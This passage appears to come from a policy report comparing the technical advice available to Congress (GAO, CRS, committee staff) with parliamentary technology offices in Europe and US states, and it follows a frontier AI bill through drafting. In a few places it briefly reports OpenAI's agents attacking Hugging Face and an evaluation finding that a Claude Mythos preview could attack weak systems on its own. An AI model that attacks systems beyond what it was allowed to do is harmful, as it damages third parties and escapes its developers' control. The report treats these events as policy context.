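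GAO's horizon-scanning series on emerging technologies has not filled the gap so far. Its first paper, in November 2024, covered gene editing, making semiconductor crystals in space, and biodegradable plastics. The second, in April 2026, covered neural implants, general-purpose robots, and the removal of space debris. GAO said in 2025 that a future paper could look at the long-term future of AI. These topics are reasonable for a series that looks about ten years ahead, but frontier AI changes too quickly for a paper every year and a half to be much use.

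In 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that studies how government works, identified four gaps in Congress's technical support. The largest was horizon scanning, and the others were short and medium-length reports, consultations, and contacts with outside experts. GAO, assessing its own work, says it has "substantially closed" all four. It has a good case for consultations, at least until 2025, but the claim seems generous for horizon scanning.

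### The Congressional Research Service

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) works for every member and committee on the same terms. A first-term member in the minority can ask it a question without going through a committee chair. An analyst might answer by phone, in person or in a memo. CRS does not recommend what Congress should do.

CRS keeps its exchanges with members confidential. A member can ask what an AI agent is without embarrassment, or ask for the best arguments against their own bill without handing them to an opponent. CRS will not publish the resulting memo, though the member may. But confidentiality also means that two offices can request the same analysis without knowing it, and that outside experts can't correct mistakes in a private memo.

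The Congressional Research Service also writes general reports for all of Congress, which the public has been able to read on an official website since 2018. A typical one, *Science and Technology Issues for the 119th Congress*, explains that responsibility for science is spread across the executive branch, with the National Science Foundation having a broad remit and other agencies using science for a particular purpose such as defence or energy. Anyone deciding which agency should run a new AI programme needs to know how these responsibilities are divided.

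A 2023 report from the Congressional Research Service introduces AI and the bills then before Congress, and a 2025 report compares American and foreign approaches to regulating it. Public reports like these are a good way for members to learn what the law already covers and what their options are. They draw mostly on published sources, so they cannot settle a dispute about a safeguard when the evidence is in a company's files.

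In recent years CRS has had about 600 staff, mostly analysts, lawyers and information specialists, who have to cover everything from farm subsidies to treaties. AI tools have not reduced their workload much yet. In tests on about 1,000 bills, fewer than 3 per cent of AI-generated summaries met CRS's standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*.

### How the two compare

| | CRS | GAO |
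|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Any member or committee | Any member for quick advice; mostly committee leaders, or Congress by law, for a full study |
| Speed | Hours to weeks for most answers | Sometimes a day for advice; about three months for a Spotlight; usually a year or more for a full assessment |
| Depth | Reviews of law, policy and published research | Interviews, expert meetings, data analysis and occasional laboratory tests |
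| Confidentiality | Private answers; public general reports | Unpublished advice; public reports, which a requester can delay for up to 30 days |
| Access to evidence | Mostly published material and voluntary help | A legal right to federal agencies' records; mostly voluntary help from companies |

A member who wants to know by tomorrow whether a bill conflicts with existing law should probably ask CRS. GAO may be the better choice for checking whether a definition in the bill makes technical sense. GAO is clearly stronger when Congress wants to know whether an agency is doing its job. For example, GAO could ask the government's AI testing centre for its records and examine how the centre reached its conclusions, even while the centre was publishing nothing.

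Neither service can normally make an AI developer hand over its logs. GAO's rights to private records are limited and mostly cover organisations that receive federal money or contracts. A committee can subpoena a company, however, and could then ask GAO to help interpret the records, though GAO has so far had little practice at reading the records of frontier models.

GAO's right to agency records also depends on agencies cooperating or a court being willing to enforce it. At a November 2026 hearing on who should run GAO, Senator Gary Peters complained that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had refused to cooperate with GAO's audits, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*, an Associated Press story.

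### GAO's budget

In April 2025 Gene Dodaro, then comptroller general and head of GAO, asked Congress for $933.9 million for fiscal 2026, a rise of 15 per cent. The House Appropriations Committee instead proposed cutting GAO's appropriation, which was then $811.9 million. FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures* puts the cut at 40 per cent, while CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress*, from an advocacy group that wants OTA back, puts it at $396.5 million, or 49 per cent. The higher figure looks right, since $396.5 million is 49 per cent of $811.9 million. A cut of that size would have left GAO with about $415 million.

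Dodaro warned appropriators in June 2025 that halving GAO's appropriation would force it to dismiss at least 2,200 people at once, or 63 per cent of its staff, MeriTalk reports. He said the cut would also undo the scientific expertise that Congress had told GAO to build. CSRL reports that officials feared GAO would lose technology assessment altogether. An agency head fighting a cut has reason to describe it in the worst terms, but GAO spends about four-fifths of its budget on people, so a cut of that size would have meant losing many of them. Because laws require much of GAO's auditing, the assessments it had chosen to start would have been among the easiest work to stop.

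Congress did not adopt the cut. It gave GAO $811.9 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Pay and health insurance costs had risen, so the flat budget paid for fewer people. FedScoop reports that almost 200 employees had left by the time Brown appeared before House appropriators in March 2026, including more than 120 who took early retirement or buyouts. Brown said that the group that runs GAO's own computer systems had lost a lot of people, and that GAO might take longer to start new studies.

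For fiscal 2027 GAO has asked for $860 million, an increase of 5.9 per cent. But GAO also receives fees, reimbursements and special funds for particular audits, and it expects those to fall by $41 million, so its total budget would grow by only $7 million, or less than 1 per cent. Even if Congress grants the full request, GAO plans to employ the equivalent of 3,210 full-time staff, about a tenth fewer than in fiscal 2024. The actual number may already be lower, since the AP put the workforce at "nearly 3,000" in November.

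The House and Senate again disagree widely on GAO's budget. In May 2026 the House committee advanced a bill that would cut it by 25 per cent, to about $609 million. On 12 November Republican appropriators in the Senate published a draft with the full $860 million, according to Heller's *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (2026). In early December Congress had not settled on either figure, and temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December. Appropriators were considering another stopgap for any bills they could not finish, which would probably keep GAO at roughly its present budget until the new Congress took up the question in 2027.

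### The dispute over impoundment

This dispute is about impoundment and has very little to do with technology. A president impounds money by withholding funds that Congress has ordered the executive to spend, and the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts the practice. GAO investigates suspected breaches, and the comptroller general can sue to have the money released. By December 2026, GAO had found that OMB had broken the law 12 times under the Trump administration, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026). OMB replies that GAO belongs to the legislative branch and has no authority over the administration.

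Heller reports that the House committee's 2027 bill would have cut GAO's budget by 25 per cent and barred the comptroller general from suing under the 1974 Act without specific authorisation from Congress. The Senate draft left out the limit on lawsuits. GAO's budget could be divided between its audits and its technology work, but nobody in this dispute seems to be trying to punish one and spare the other, so STAA loses money because its parent agency has angered the White House.

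GAO has also been without a permanent head since Dodaro retired in 2025. By law, a commission of ten members of Congress from both parties and both chambers draws up a list of at least three candidates, and the president nominates a comptroller general for a single 15-year term. The long term is meant to keep the job out of electoral politics. The last search took more than a year. This time, members had 24 hours to suggest names (Heckman, 2026, *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*).

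President Trump chose Eric Ueland in November 2026, after Republicans lost the midterm elections but before they gave up control of the Senate. Ueland was a deputy director of OMB, which GAO had found had broken the law. His superior there, Russell Vought, has argued that GAO should not exist. Ueland told senators that he disagreed with Vought on this and would not be anybody's "stooge". He said he had avoided reading GAO's findings on impoundment so as not to prejudge them.

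On 1 December a Senate committee approved Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO by eight votes to seven, along party lines, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. The full Senate still had to vote. Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*, reports that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, was keeping Ueland out of a group of nominees the Senate planned to confirm together. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, was also uneasy. She pointed out that only GAO can sue over impoundment, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury*, which also mentions about two dozen open GAO inquiries into the administration's spending.

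Ueland has defenders. Rand Paul, who chairs the committee that approved him, praised GAO's objectivity but argued that waste had grown under Dodaro because Congress ignored GAO's advice. Senator James Lankford called Ueland a great candidate but was unsure whether the White House had respected the spirit of the law. Arguably, a comptroller general whom Republicans trust would also make it easier to protect GAO's budget in the House.

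That argument might have worked better with a nominee from the commission's list. In an open letter, 540 former GAO employees warned that a party that saw the agency's leadership as partisan could easily dismiss even strong evidence. OTA's closure supports their warning. If the Senate confirms Ueland, he could serve until 2041. Democrats would be suspicious of an AI assessment published under him that happened to favour the administration's view, regardless of who wrote it.

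### The tax report that CRS withdrew

CRS also depends on politicians, because the president appoints the Librarian of Congress, who oversees it. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the librarian, Carla Hayden, and tried to install a Justice Department official as acting librarian. CRS holds members' private questions about the administration, so members had good reason to care who ran the library.

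The best-known case of pressure came from inside Congress. In September 2012, CRS published a report by one of its economists, Thomas Hungerford, on top income tax rates since 1945. He found no clear link between cutting those rates and economic growth, but he found signs that the cuts were associated with a greater concentration of income at the top. A presidential election was less than eight weeks away, and the two parties were arguing about whether to extend tax cuts for high earners.

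Republican senators complained about the report's methods and about phrases such as "tax cuts for the rich". CRS withdrew it on 28 September. The New York Times broke the story on 1 November, reporting that the agency's managers had acted against the advice of its economists. CRS reissued the report in December, after the election, with some wording changed but the same main conclusion.

Some of the criticism was fair. So much else changed in the American economy after 1945 that comparing tax rates with growth cannot prove much about cause, and a nonpartisan service should avoid campaign slogans. But CRS could have addressed both complaints by correcting the report without withdrawing it, and the conclusion survived, which suggests that there was no urgent error to remove. The withdrawal kept the official version from Congress during the weeks when it was most relevant, although Democrats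 posted their own copies.

People found out about this case because the report was already circulating. If Hungerford had written a confidential memo, a complaint could have changed it without anyone outside CRS and the member's office knowing. A CRS analyst writing about frontier AI could face a similar objection, perhaps from a member whose state is home to a large developer, and nobody can tell from CRS's published reports how often that happens.

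## How do other parliaments and US states obtain technical analysis?

France, Britain and Germany each gave their parliament a technology office while OTA was still running, and all three offices continued after it closed. The German office published a review of seven OTA studies in June 1994, according to a handbook by the Bundestag (2025), Germany's lower house. None of the three copied OTA's design. According to the *Organisational rules* of EPTA, the European network of such bodies, some parliaments have a permanent committee of legislators, some have a unit within their own administration, and some rely on an independent institute. France chose a committee, Britain chose a unit, and Germany and the Netherlands use institutes.

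### Britain's office inside parliament

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) serves both the Commons and the Lords. Its head, Bennett (2026), reports in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* that it has 13 permanent staff, eight of them researchers. The House of Commons Library, which is in the same department, answers members' quick and confidential questions, much as CRS does in Washington, while POST usually takes questions only about its own recent publications.

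POST can produce about 30 major briefings a year because about 30 doctoral students help its eight permanent researchers. Each student spends 13 weeks at POST and does much of the research and drafting for one briefing, supervised by a member of staff. Outside research bodies pay the students, who together contribute about seven and a half person-years of work each year, nearly as much as the permanent researchers.

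Members, their staff and parliamentary teams can all suggest topics. POST first checks that no other research team in parliament is covering the subject, then ranks the suggestions by how much they would help parliament, how timely they are, and how much POST's method would add. A board of MPs, peers and senior scientists discusses the resulting proposals about four times a year. Parties have seats on the board in proportion to their strength in parliament. The board only advises, and under POST's *Editorial policy* the head and the authors decide what to cover and what to leave out. OTA's staff had less freedom because a board of legislators set the office's policies.

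POST then invites contributions from every university in the country. The student spends the first three weeks on the literature and the scope, conducts at most 15 interviews, and finishes a draft by week eight. Two colleagues from other parliamentary research teams check it for impartiality. It goes to outside reviewers by week ten, and they have ten working days to review it. The head of POST and a professional editor read it in week 13. The main text is limited to 3,600 words and makes no recommendations. A briefing takes three to six months in total.

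POST's outside reviewers include the government department or regulator concerned. This catches mistakes well, but on frontier AI the department would be commenting on an account of its own policy. POST limits the risk of bias by asking reviewers to comment only on accuracy, impartiality and focus, and by making the final decision on the text itself.

Bennett argues that POST can take on any subject because it draws on outside experts and so does not need deep technical knowledge of its own. This approach probably works for most subjects, since university researchers have usually published what is known. The argument is less convincing for frontier AI, where developers hold much of the evidence. A student who interviews a company's engineer needs to know enough to notice what the engineer has left out.

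POST also publishes shorter pieces, such as *Artificial intelligence for cyber resilience*, which came out in June 2026, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. It was written by a doctoral student, the head of parliament's Science, Digital and Technology Hub, and an academic who advises parliament on AI while keeping a university post. POST (2026) explained that AI can help defenders spot unusual activity on a network, detect fraudulent emails and find flaws in software. It named four obstacles to making the country more resilient: outdated computer systems, threats from frontier AI, dependence on foreign suppliers and a shortage of skills. On frontier AI, it reported that the government's AI Security Institute had found in April that a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself.

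That finding was about two months old, which is recent for a parliamentary briefing, and a member who read it would at least have been less surprised by the news in July. But the briefing devotes only two paragraphs to frontier AI, and its evidence on what AI can do comes from government bodies. None of the nine people POST thanked worked at a frontier developer; all were at universities or the National Edge AI Hub. (Edge AI means models that run on a device such as a phone or laptop, which the briefing covers in a separate section.) The briefing does not discuss how developers contain a model under test or how anyone could check, so it would not have helped the Commons committee that wrote to the minister in September to judge his answers.

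In 2024, POST also asked hundreds of experts which issues parliament might face in the next five years, and used an AI tool to help sort the replies. Bennett concedes that POST still can't anticipate every subject members will want a briefing on. POST and the Commons Library are now developing a faster kind of briefing that outside experts would help write.

### France's committee of legislators

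France created its Parliamentary Office for the Evaluation of Scientific and Technological Choices (OPECST) by a law of 8 July 1983 (OPECST, 2023). It is a committee of 18 deputies and 18 senators. For each study, two or three members act as rapporteurs, who hold the hearings, sign the report and defend it before their colleagues, with help from parliamentary officials. The other members then vote on whether to adopt and publish it. OPECST also meets once a year with its council of scientists for a general discussion. In May 2025, they discussed how researchers use AI (OPECST, 2025).

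OPECST's main report on AI took about 16 months. The leaders of both chambers made a rare joint request for it in July 2023, as part of the committee's fortieth anniversary, and OPECST (2024) examined the finished text on 28 November 2024. By April 2026, one of the report's rapporteurs, the Socialist senator Corinne Narassiguin, was telling colleagues that parts of it were already obsolete.

The update was much quicker. OPECST held a public hearing on 2 April 2026, and four weeks later it unanimously adopted conclusions by Narassiguin and Alexandre Sabatou, a deputy from the far-right National Rally. The record of that meeting, OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 223* (2026), summarises them. The rapporteurs identified two big changes since 2024: models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and AI agents. They worried about how much energy the largest models consume and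 about how few firms, all American or Chinese, can afford to build them.

Their answer was "frugal" AI, meaning smaller models built for specific uses, which they thought France was well placed to develop. They also called for varied basic research, better estimates of AI's effect on the climate, and more training for staff and students. They wanted companies to deal with employees who use AI tools without permission. The last of their seven recommendations was to enforce French and European AI rules strictly.

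The seven recommendations are of little use to someone drafting rules on frontier AI, because none covers how to test the most capable models or what to do if people lose control of one. Most are about helping French research and industry, which may be why they passed so easily. A minister can learn something about what parliament might support from agreement between a Socialist and a member of the National Rally, which isn't possible from a POST briefing. But their agreement isn't evidence that frugal models will be able to compete with the largest ones.

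On the same morning, OPECST rejected a study on the risks of certain insecticides, which the chair of the National Assembly's economic affairs committee had asked about in September 2025. The note written in response to that request dealt with acetamiprid, which France bans and the rest of the European Union allows until 2033. A senator was proposing to permit a different insecticide that works the same way. A Socialist and a member of the National Rally again wrote the note together, and they agreed that studies gave cause for concern about harm to wildlife and people.

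OPECST's president, the conservative senator Stéphane Piednoir, said he did not object to a note calling the product harmful, but complained that this one gave too few figures for doses and pollution, interpreted every uncertainty in the same direction, ignored changes in farming, and cited the European food safety agency without hearing from it. Michaël Weber, a co-author, replied that the figures were in the footnotes and listed some of them. Piednoir offered to let the authors hold more hearings and revise the text. Weber preferred a vote, and the note failed on a six-six tie.

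Some of those objections seem fair, and reviewers at POST or GAO would probably have raised them too, but months earlier and without a vote on the outcome. At OPECST, 12 of the 36 legislators decided whether a scientific text could appear under the committee's name while a related bill was pending. They did not approve it, even though its two authors came from hostile parties and had agreed on every word. The public can still read most of the findings because the authors presented them in detail at the meeting, and the record is public.

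### Germany's institute under contract

Since 1990 the Bundestag has paid an outside institute to run its Office of Technology Assessment, known as TAB. The Bundestag says that keeping the office outside its own administration allows closer links to existing expertise, more flexibility, and less risk of interference by parties. A research institute in Karlsruhe won the original contract and still runs the office. The responsible committee awarded the 2018 contract unanimously after a public call for bids. Under that contract, the institute worked for five years with two partners, one of which specialised in horizon scanning. A fixed term lets parliament change contractors without abolishing the service, but a contractor hoping for renewal has a reason to avoid displeasing parliament.

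Party groups and committees propose the topics. Each party group then sends one member to a small panel, which chooses among the proposals by consensus. The Bundestag's research committee confirms the choice and signs off the finished reports. Because the panel decides by consensus, even the smallest party group can block a study. The panel has still approved studies of gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, and military uses of quantum technology. The consensus rule also makes it difficult for a party to claim later, as Republicans did of OTA, that the office works only for the other side.

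In 2024 and 2025 the office completed eight full assessments and six shorter ones, and published 18 brief profiles of emerging technologies, according to TAB (2026). One of the shorter assessments found that deepfakes, realistic fake recordings or images made with AI, do harm in many areas but can be useful in education and entertainment. It also identified gaps in the law and discussed what engineers, the state and civil society could each do about them. Unlike a POST briefing, a full TAB assessment sets out options for parliament.

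TAB's 2023 study of ChatGPT is an early example of how quickly such an office can work. The Bundestag's research committee ordered it on 10 February (TAB, *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems*, 2023) and published it ten weeks later, on 21 April (TAB, *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag*, 2023). That was less than five months after ChatGPT's launch, sooner than the six months Transformer reports.

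*ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht 2023) covered how language models work and their possible uses and effects. The committee had asked for particular attention to schools and universities, and discussed the results with other experts at a public meeting that month. It helped that TAB had followed AI for some time and that a single author wrote the paper. The experience was one reason TAB introduced its shorter format.

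TAB has been slower with AI agents. In spring 2026 the research committee's chair asked the Bundestag for study topics and received about 50. On 24 June the committee approved 12, including one on the potential and risks of AI agents (TAB 2026). Seventeen days later, OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face. TAB will work through the 12 studies one after another until the end of 2027, so committee members could wait more than a year for the study on agents unless they schedule it early. They could instead order an urgent study, as they did for ChatGPT.

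Elections cause further delay. After Germany's election in early 2025, the Bundestag had to form a new research committee and a new panel to choose topics. An office that needs every party's consent can't easily begin new work until the parties have appointed the people who give that consent.

### The Netherlands, Austria and Catalonia

The Dutch Rathenau Institute is less closely tied to parliament than TAB is. The education and science minister set it up in 1986, on the advice of a commission led by the physicist Gerhart Rathenau, and it has been part of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences since 1994. It advises parliament, but its own board sets its programme. Its core funding comes from the government, so parliament can't replace it by letting a contract lapse. The institute also addresses the general public. The Dutch projects that EPTA lists as new include one on digital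 autonomy and one on whether convenience serves people, neither of which is specifically about frontier AI.

Smaller parliaments draw on the expertise of outside institutions. Austria's parliament gets regular reports on emerging technologies from an institute of the Austrian Academy of Sciences, which writes them with the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB. The May 2026 edition is by Fischer, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung*. The Austrian and German parliaments can therefore use some of the same researchers without creating a joint office. In Catalonia, a joint body of legislators and scientific institutions picks a topic and asks one of the institutions to report on it. The institution uses its own staff and money, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. This is cheap for the parliament, but it depends on an institution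 having the right people available and being willing to lend them.

### The European Parliament

The European Parliament combines several of these arrangements. Its research service, which took its present form in 2013, writes briefings for all members, as CRS does for Congress. A group of members, the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA), chooses subjects for longer studies. Outside researchers write most of these under contract, and officials in the research service manage the work. Politicians therefore control the agenda, as in France, but they don't write the studies.

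Members have also organised their own oversight of AI through a working group drawn from several committees, which meets every month to follow how governments and the European Commission are applying the EU's AI Act. The group has questioned the Commission's AI Office, the people who drafted the code of practice for general-purpose models, data protection authorities, companies and consumer groups.

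In April 2026 the group invited members of national parliaments to compare notes on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for testing AI systems before they go on sale. One of the group's chairs, Brando Benifei, told them that by March only eight countries had named an authority as their central contact point, which they had been required to do since August 2025. The Belgian delegate, who reported on the meeting in *Échange interparlementaire* (Keuten 2026), said that politicians in his country were using the word "sandbox" mainly to make announcements sound exciting. Legislators could learn both of these things by asking, but they would need technical staff to find out whether a sandbox was any good at detecting a dangerous system.

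| Body | Who picks the topics | Who writes | Who approves the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| POST (UK) | Its head and authors, with advice from a cross-party board | Staff and doctoral students | The head of POST, after internal and outside review |
| OPECST (France) | Chamber leaders, committees or OPECST itself | Legislators, helped by officials | OPECST's members, by vote |
| TAB (Germany) | One member from each party group, by consensus | An outside institute | The research committee |
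| Rathenau (Netherlands) | Its own board | Its own researchers | The institute |
| STOA (European Parliament) | A panel of members | Mostly contractors | The panel, with research service officials |

### Two institutes that lost their place

Institutes outside parliament can also be abolished. The Danish Board of Technology, known for asking panels of ordinary citizens to question experts, ceased to exist as a public body in June 2012, and a non-profit foundation with the same name replaced it. EPTA explains that a Danish foundation of this type lives on what it earns. The new board therefore has to find clients and win projects, which makes it harder to study subjects that nobody will pay for.

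Six months later the Flemish Parliament abolished its own Society and Technology Institute, which had advised it since 2000. The assessment work and several employees moved to a much larger research organisation, the Flemish Institute for Technological Research. Amo Houghton had proposed a similar move for OTA in 1995, with most of its analysts going to CRS. Unlike Congress, Flanders kept some of its experienced staff, but they now worked for an organisation that mainly developed technology, so they were no longer a separate source of advice for parliament.

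The two bodies that did not last had separate budgets, as OTA did, and a separate budget is easy to identify when a government or parliament wants to save money. POST is a small part of a larger department, and OPECST consists of legislators who can defend it. That might explain why they have lasted, but TAB and the Rathenau Institute have lasted too, and a few cases can't establish the reason.

### American states

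Legislators in 48 states have introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, according to Transformer. Several states, including California and New York, have passed laws on frontier AI. Most of their legislatures have much smaller staffs than Congress, and none has anything like GAO's technology team.

California's legislature is among the best equipped. Its Legislative Analyst's Office has given both parties nonpartisan advice since 1941, though mostly about the budget. For analysis of a bill's content, members depend on committee staff. Before each vote, these staff publish an analysis in which they explain existing law, point out problems with the text and list the bill's supporters and opponents. They work for the committee's chair, and the Republican minority has its own analysts. Since 2009, the nonprofit California Council on Science and Technology has also placed scientists and engineers in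 legislative offices for a year at a time.

California's legislators had people who could read a frontier AI bill closely, but no office of their own that could study the technology at length. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their 2025 report influenced the law he signed that September and was the fullest technical study behind it.

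New York relies more on party staff. The majority and the minority in each chamber employ their own analysts, and the sponsor of a bill provides the memo that explains it. Alex Bores, who sponsored the state's frontier AI law in the Assembly, has a master's degree in computer science. A legislature can't count on having a sponsor with that training, and opponents of the bill had no neutral office to ask whether Bores was right. In Illinois, party staff also analyse bills. Members can send research questions to a bipartisan commission, which absorbed the legislature's separate research unit in 2018, but it works mainly on the state's finances and pensions.

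Part-time legislatures are more likely to share staff between the parties, because few could afford a separate staff for each party. Wyoming's legislature can meet for at most 60 days every two years, and one nonpartisan office drafts bills and does research for all members. Such an office can't keep a specialist in every subject. In Missouri, scientists at a nonprofit group, the MOST Policy Initiative, provide some of this expertise by writing short notes on scientific questions for members of both parties.

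State legislators have mostly shared bills with one another rather than technical analysis. Starting in 2023, legislators from dozens of states met in a working group on AI that the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank with corporate supporters, helped to run. Similar proposals on automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing soon appeared in several states. Colorado passed one in 2024 and postponed it in 2025 before it took effect, partly because businesses and the governor thought it unworkable. The group gave members with hardly any staff a text to start from, but no one to work out in advance what the text would require in practice, and a flaw in a shared bill can spread quickly from state to state.

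### What would work in Congress

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that civil servants develop more of the policy in parliamentary systems, whereas Congress has to write the laws itself. In Britain, officials and government lawyers work on a government bill for months before it reaches MPs. MPs mainly need to understand the bill and find its weak points, so a short briefing without recommendations suits them well. A congressional committee may have to define "frontier model" itself. It needs someone to comment on its draft, sometimes by the next day, as GAO did in July 2024. POST and TAB were not designed for that. The European Parliament is more like Congress, because its members rewrite the Commission's proposed laws in detail.

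The small size of the European offices is also a poor guide for Congress. POST manages with 13 people partly because the Commons Library answers the daily questions and the government does the drafting. GAO's technology team already had 166 people in 2024.

TAB's ten-week study should be easier to imitate, since it required only a clear request, an author who already knew the field and a committee willing to accept a short paper. GAO's first assessment of generative AI appeared in June 2024, 14 months after TAB's. POST's practice of putting doctoral students in a central office could also work in Washington. A student at POST has a supervisor and several reviewers, and every member can read the finished briefing.

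Congress should be more careful with the French and German voting rules. With only two large parties, choosing topics by consensus would give each party a veto over every study. That might be tolerable for the annual programme if some of the budget were exempt, so that staff could begin urgent work without both parties' agreement. A vote on the text is riskier, because a committee with equal numbers from each party could deadlock whenever a finding embarrassed one of them, as happened in the six-to-six French vote on acetamiprid. OTA's board approved the release of the taggants report without having to endorse its contents. Under that rule, the French study could have been published.

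## What can experts in committees and members' offices do that a central office cannot?

A member of Congress's own aides and the staff of the committees the member sits on can advise on bargaining, such as whether to give up a clause in an AI bill in return for another office's support. A GAO or CRS analyst can explain what the clause would do but can't advise the member to trade it away, because the other office is also a client.

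An aide takes the member's aims as given. If the member has already decided that frontier developers should pay for outside audits, a technically trained aide tries to write an audit requirement that works, and warns the member in private if it won't. The aide can also negotiate wording with other offices. If a witness dodges a question at a hearing, the aide can suggest a better one on the spot.

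Central staff can be quick and discreet too. GAO has commented on an AI bill within a day, and CRS keeps members' questions confidential. But central staff mostly wait to be asked, and they have to stay neutral about what the member does with the answer. An aide who notices a bad definition in a bill can object before anyone thinks to ask GAO.

### One bill, from draft to rewrite

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Two more House members from each party joined them. The draft built on the work of a bipartisan House task force, according to a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff (*House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI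 Governance Framework*).

Obernolte is an unusual sponsor because he is a technical expert. The L.A. Times opinion column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) recounts that he entered AI contests as a teenager, studied at Caltech and left UCLA with a master's degree to make video games. That training should help him tell a sensible objection from a bad one. But he left university decades before frontier models existed (one of his early games was "NFL '95"), so even he needs advice from people who have worked on current systems.

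The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* sets out the bill's main duties. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes, and hire an auditor licensed by the federal AI testing centre. It would also have to report a critical safety incident to the centre within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

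Someone has to decide when the 15 days for reporting an incident begin. Suppose the attack on Hugging Face had counted as a critical incident. It began to peak on 11 July, and OpenAI did not find evidence of its own agents' role until 20 July. If the 15 days had started on 11 July, the company would have had six days left to report. If they had started with the discovery, it would have had until 4 August, but that rule would also give developers with poor monitoring more time than those with good monitoring. An aide who knows how developers monitor their models could propose starting the 15 days when a competent developer should have noticed the incident.

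For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws aimed at how companies develop AI models, but not state laws on how people use them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office expected this to affect parts of a California law on watermarking AI-generated content. A developer can build a watermark into the model or add it afterwards in the product, so whether such a law concerns development or use is partly a technical question.

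The audit rules follow an approach that Fathom (2026), a nonprofit, says it developed and promoted. Fathom praised the bill that came out of the draft for making auditors "accountable for real-world outcomes". But the June draft protected auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, so the government would have held them to account mainly by revoking their licences. A member may think that is enough, but ought to hear about it from someone other than Fathom.

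The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if it had stayed a single bill, so the sponsors split it up. Saxena reports that in July the House Science Committee approved 11 bills carrying most of the package. The sponsors put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July and which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-September none of the bills had reached the House floor, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

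Aides and central staff can affect a bill like this at different points:

| Stage | What has to be decided | What an aide or committee specialist can do | What GAO or CRS can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Who must report what, and by when | Write definitions that fit the sponsors' aims | Check the wording against existing law and technical practice |
| Comments on the draft | Which outside objections to accept | Separate real problems from lobbying, then redraft | Compare options without choosing one |
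| Committee | What to ask witnesses and which amendments to support | Prepare follow-up questions and negotiate amendments | Brief both parties' staff on the same terms |
| Bargaining between sponsors | What each side can give up | Work out which trades would leave the rules workable | Explain what a compromise would do, if an office asks |
| After the law passes | Whether it works | Read the reports and press the agency | Carry out long studies |

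The draft would have ordered three studies from GAO. One, which no single aide could do, was to examine whether developers protect their models' weights well enough. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.)

After Democrats won the House in November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for developers whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. An expert aide could help define "little human involvement" so that the sponsors would not have to rely on developers for a definition. But the sponsors' disagreement over how much to leave to the states is political, and better technical advice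 would not settle it.

### How many staff Congress has

Congress has fewer people to do this work in House committees than it had in the 1970s. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, and Petersen and Wolanin (2023), in *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*, took their figures from the chambers' telephone directories, so the numbers are approximate:

| | 1977 | Highest | Latest |
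|---|---|---|---|
| House committees | 1,891 | 2,233 (1992) | 1,170 (2023) |
| House members' offices | 6,556 | 7,360 (2009) | 6,680 (2023) |
| Senate committees | 1,084 | 1,307 (1980) | 1,194 (2022) |
| Senators' Washington offices | 2,068 | 2,521 (2006) | 2,507 (2022) |

Almost all of the fall in House committee staff came in 1995, when the new Republican majority cut staff from 1,947 to 1,258. Congress closed OTA the same year. The Energy and Commerce Committee, which now has the FRONTIER Act before it, had 88 staff in 2023 for a remit that also includes communications and consumer protection. The Science Committee had 44.

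House members' offices have stayed about the same size, partly because the law limits each to 18 permanent staff. The average office had 15 people in 2023, and only about eight worked in Washington. Those eight have to handle the member's schedule, the press and every subject that comes to a vote, so few offices can spare someone to work only on AI. Senators have about 25 people each in Washington, which makes it easier to have a specialist.

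Neither count shows how many of these people have technical training. According to Petersen, the House does not appear to keep an official record of how many staff work in each office, so it is unlikely to know how many could understand a developer's test results.

### The case for spreading experts around

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that legislatures need experts to solve problems they have already defined. They argue that legislatures also need many sources with different perspectives to notice problems in the first place, even if those sources overlap and contradict one another. A single office has one set of managers and one list of topics, so it may miss problems that are not on the list.

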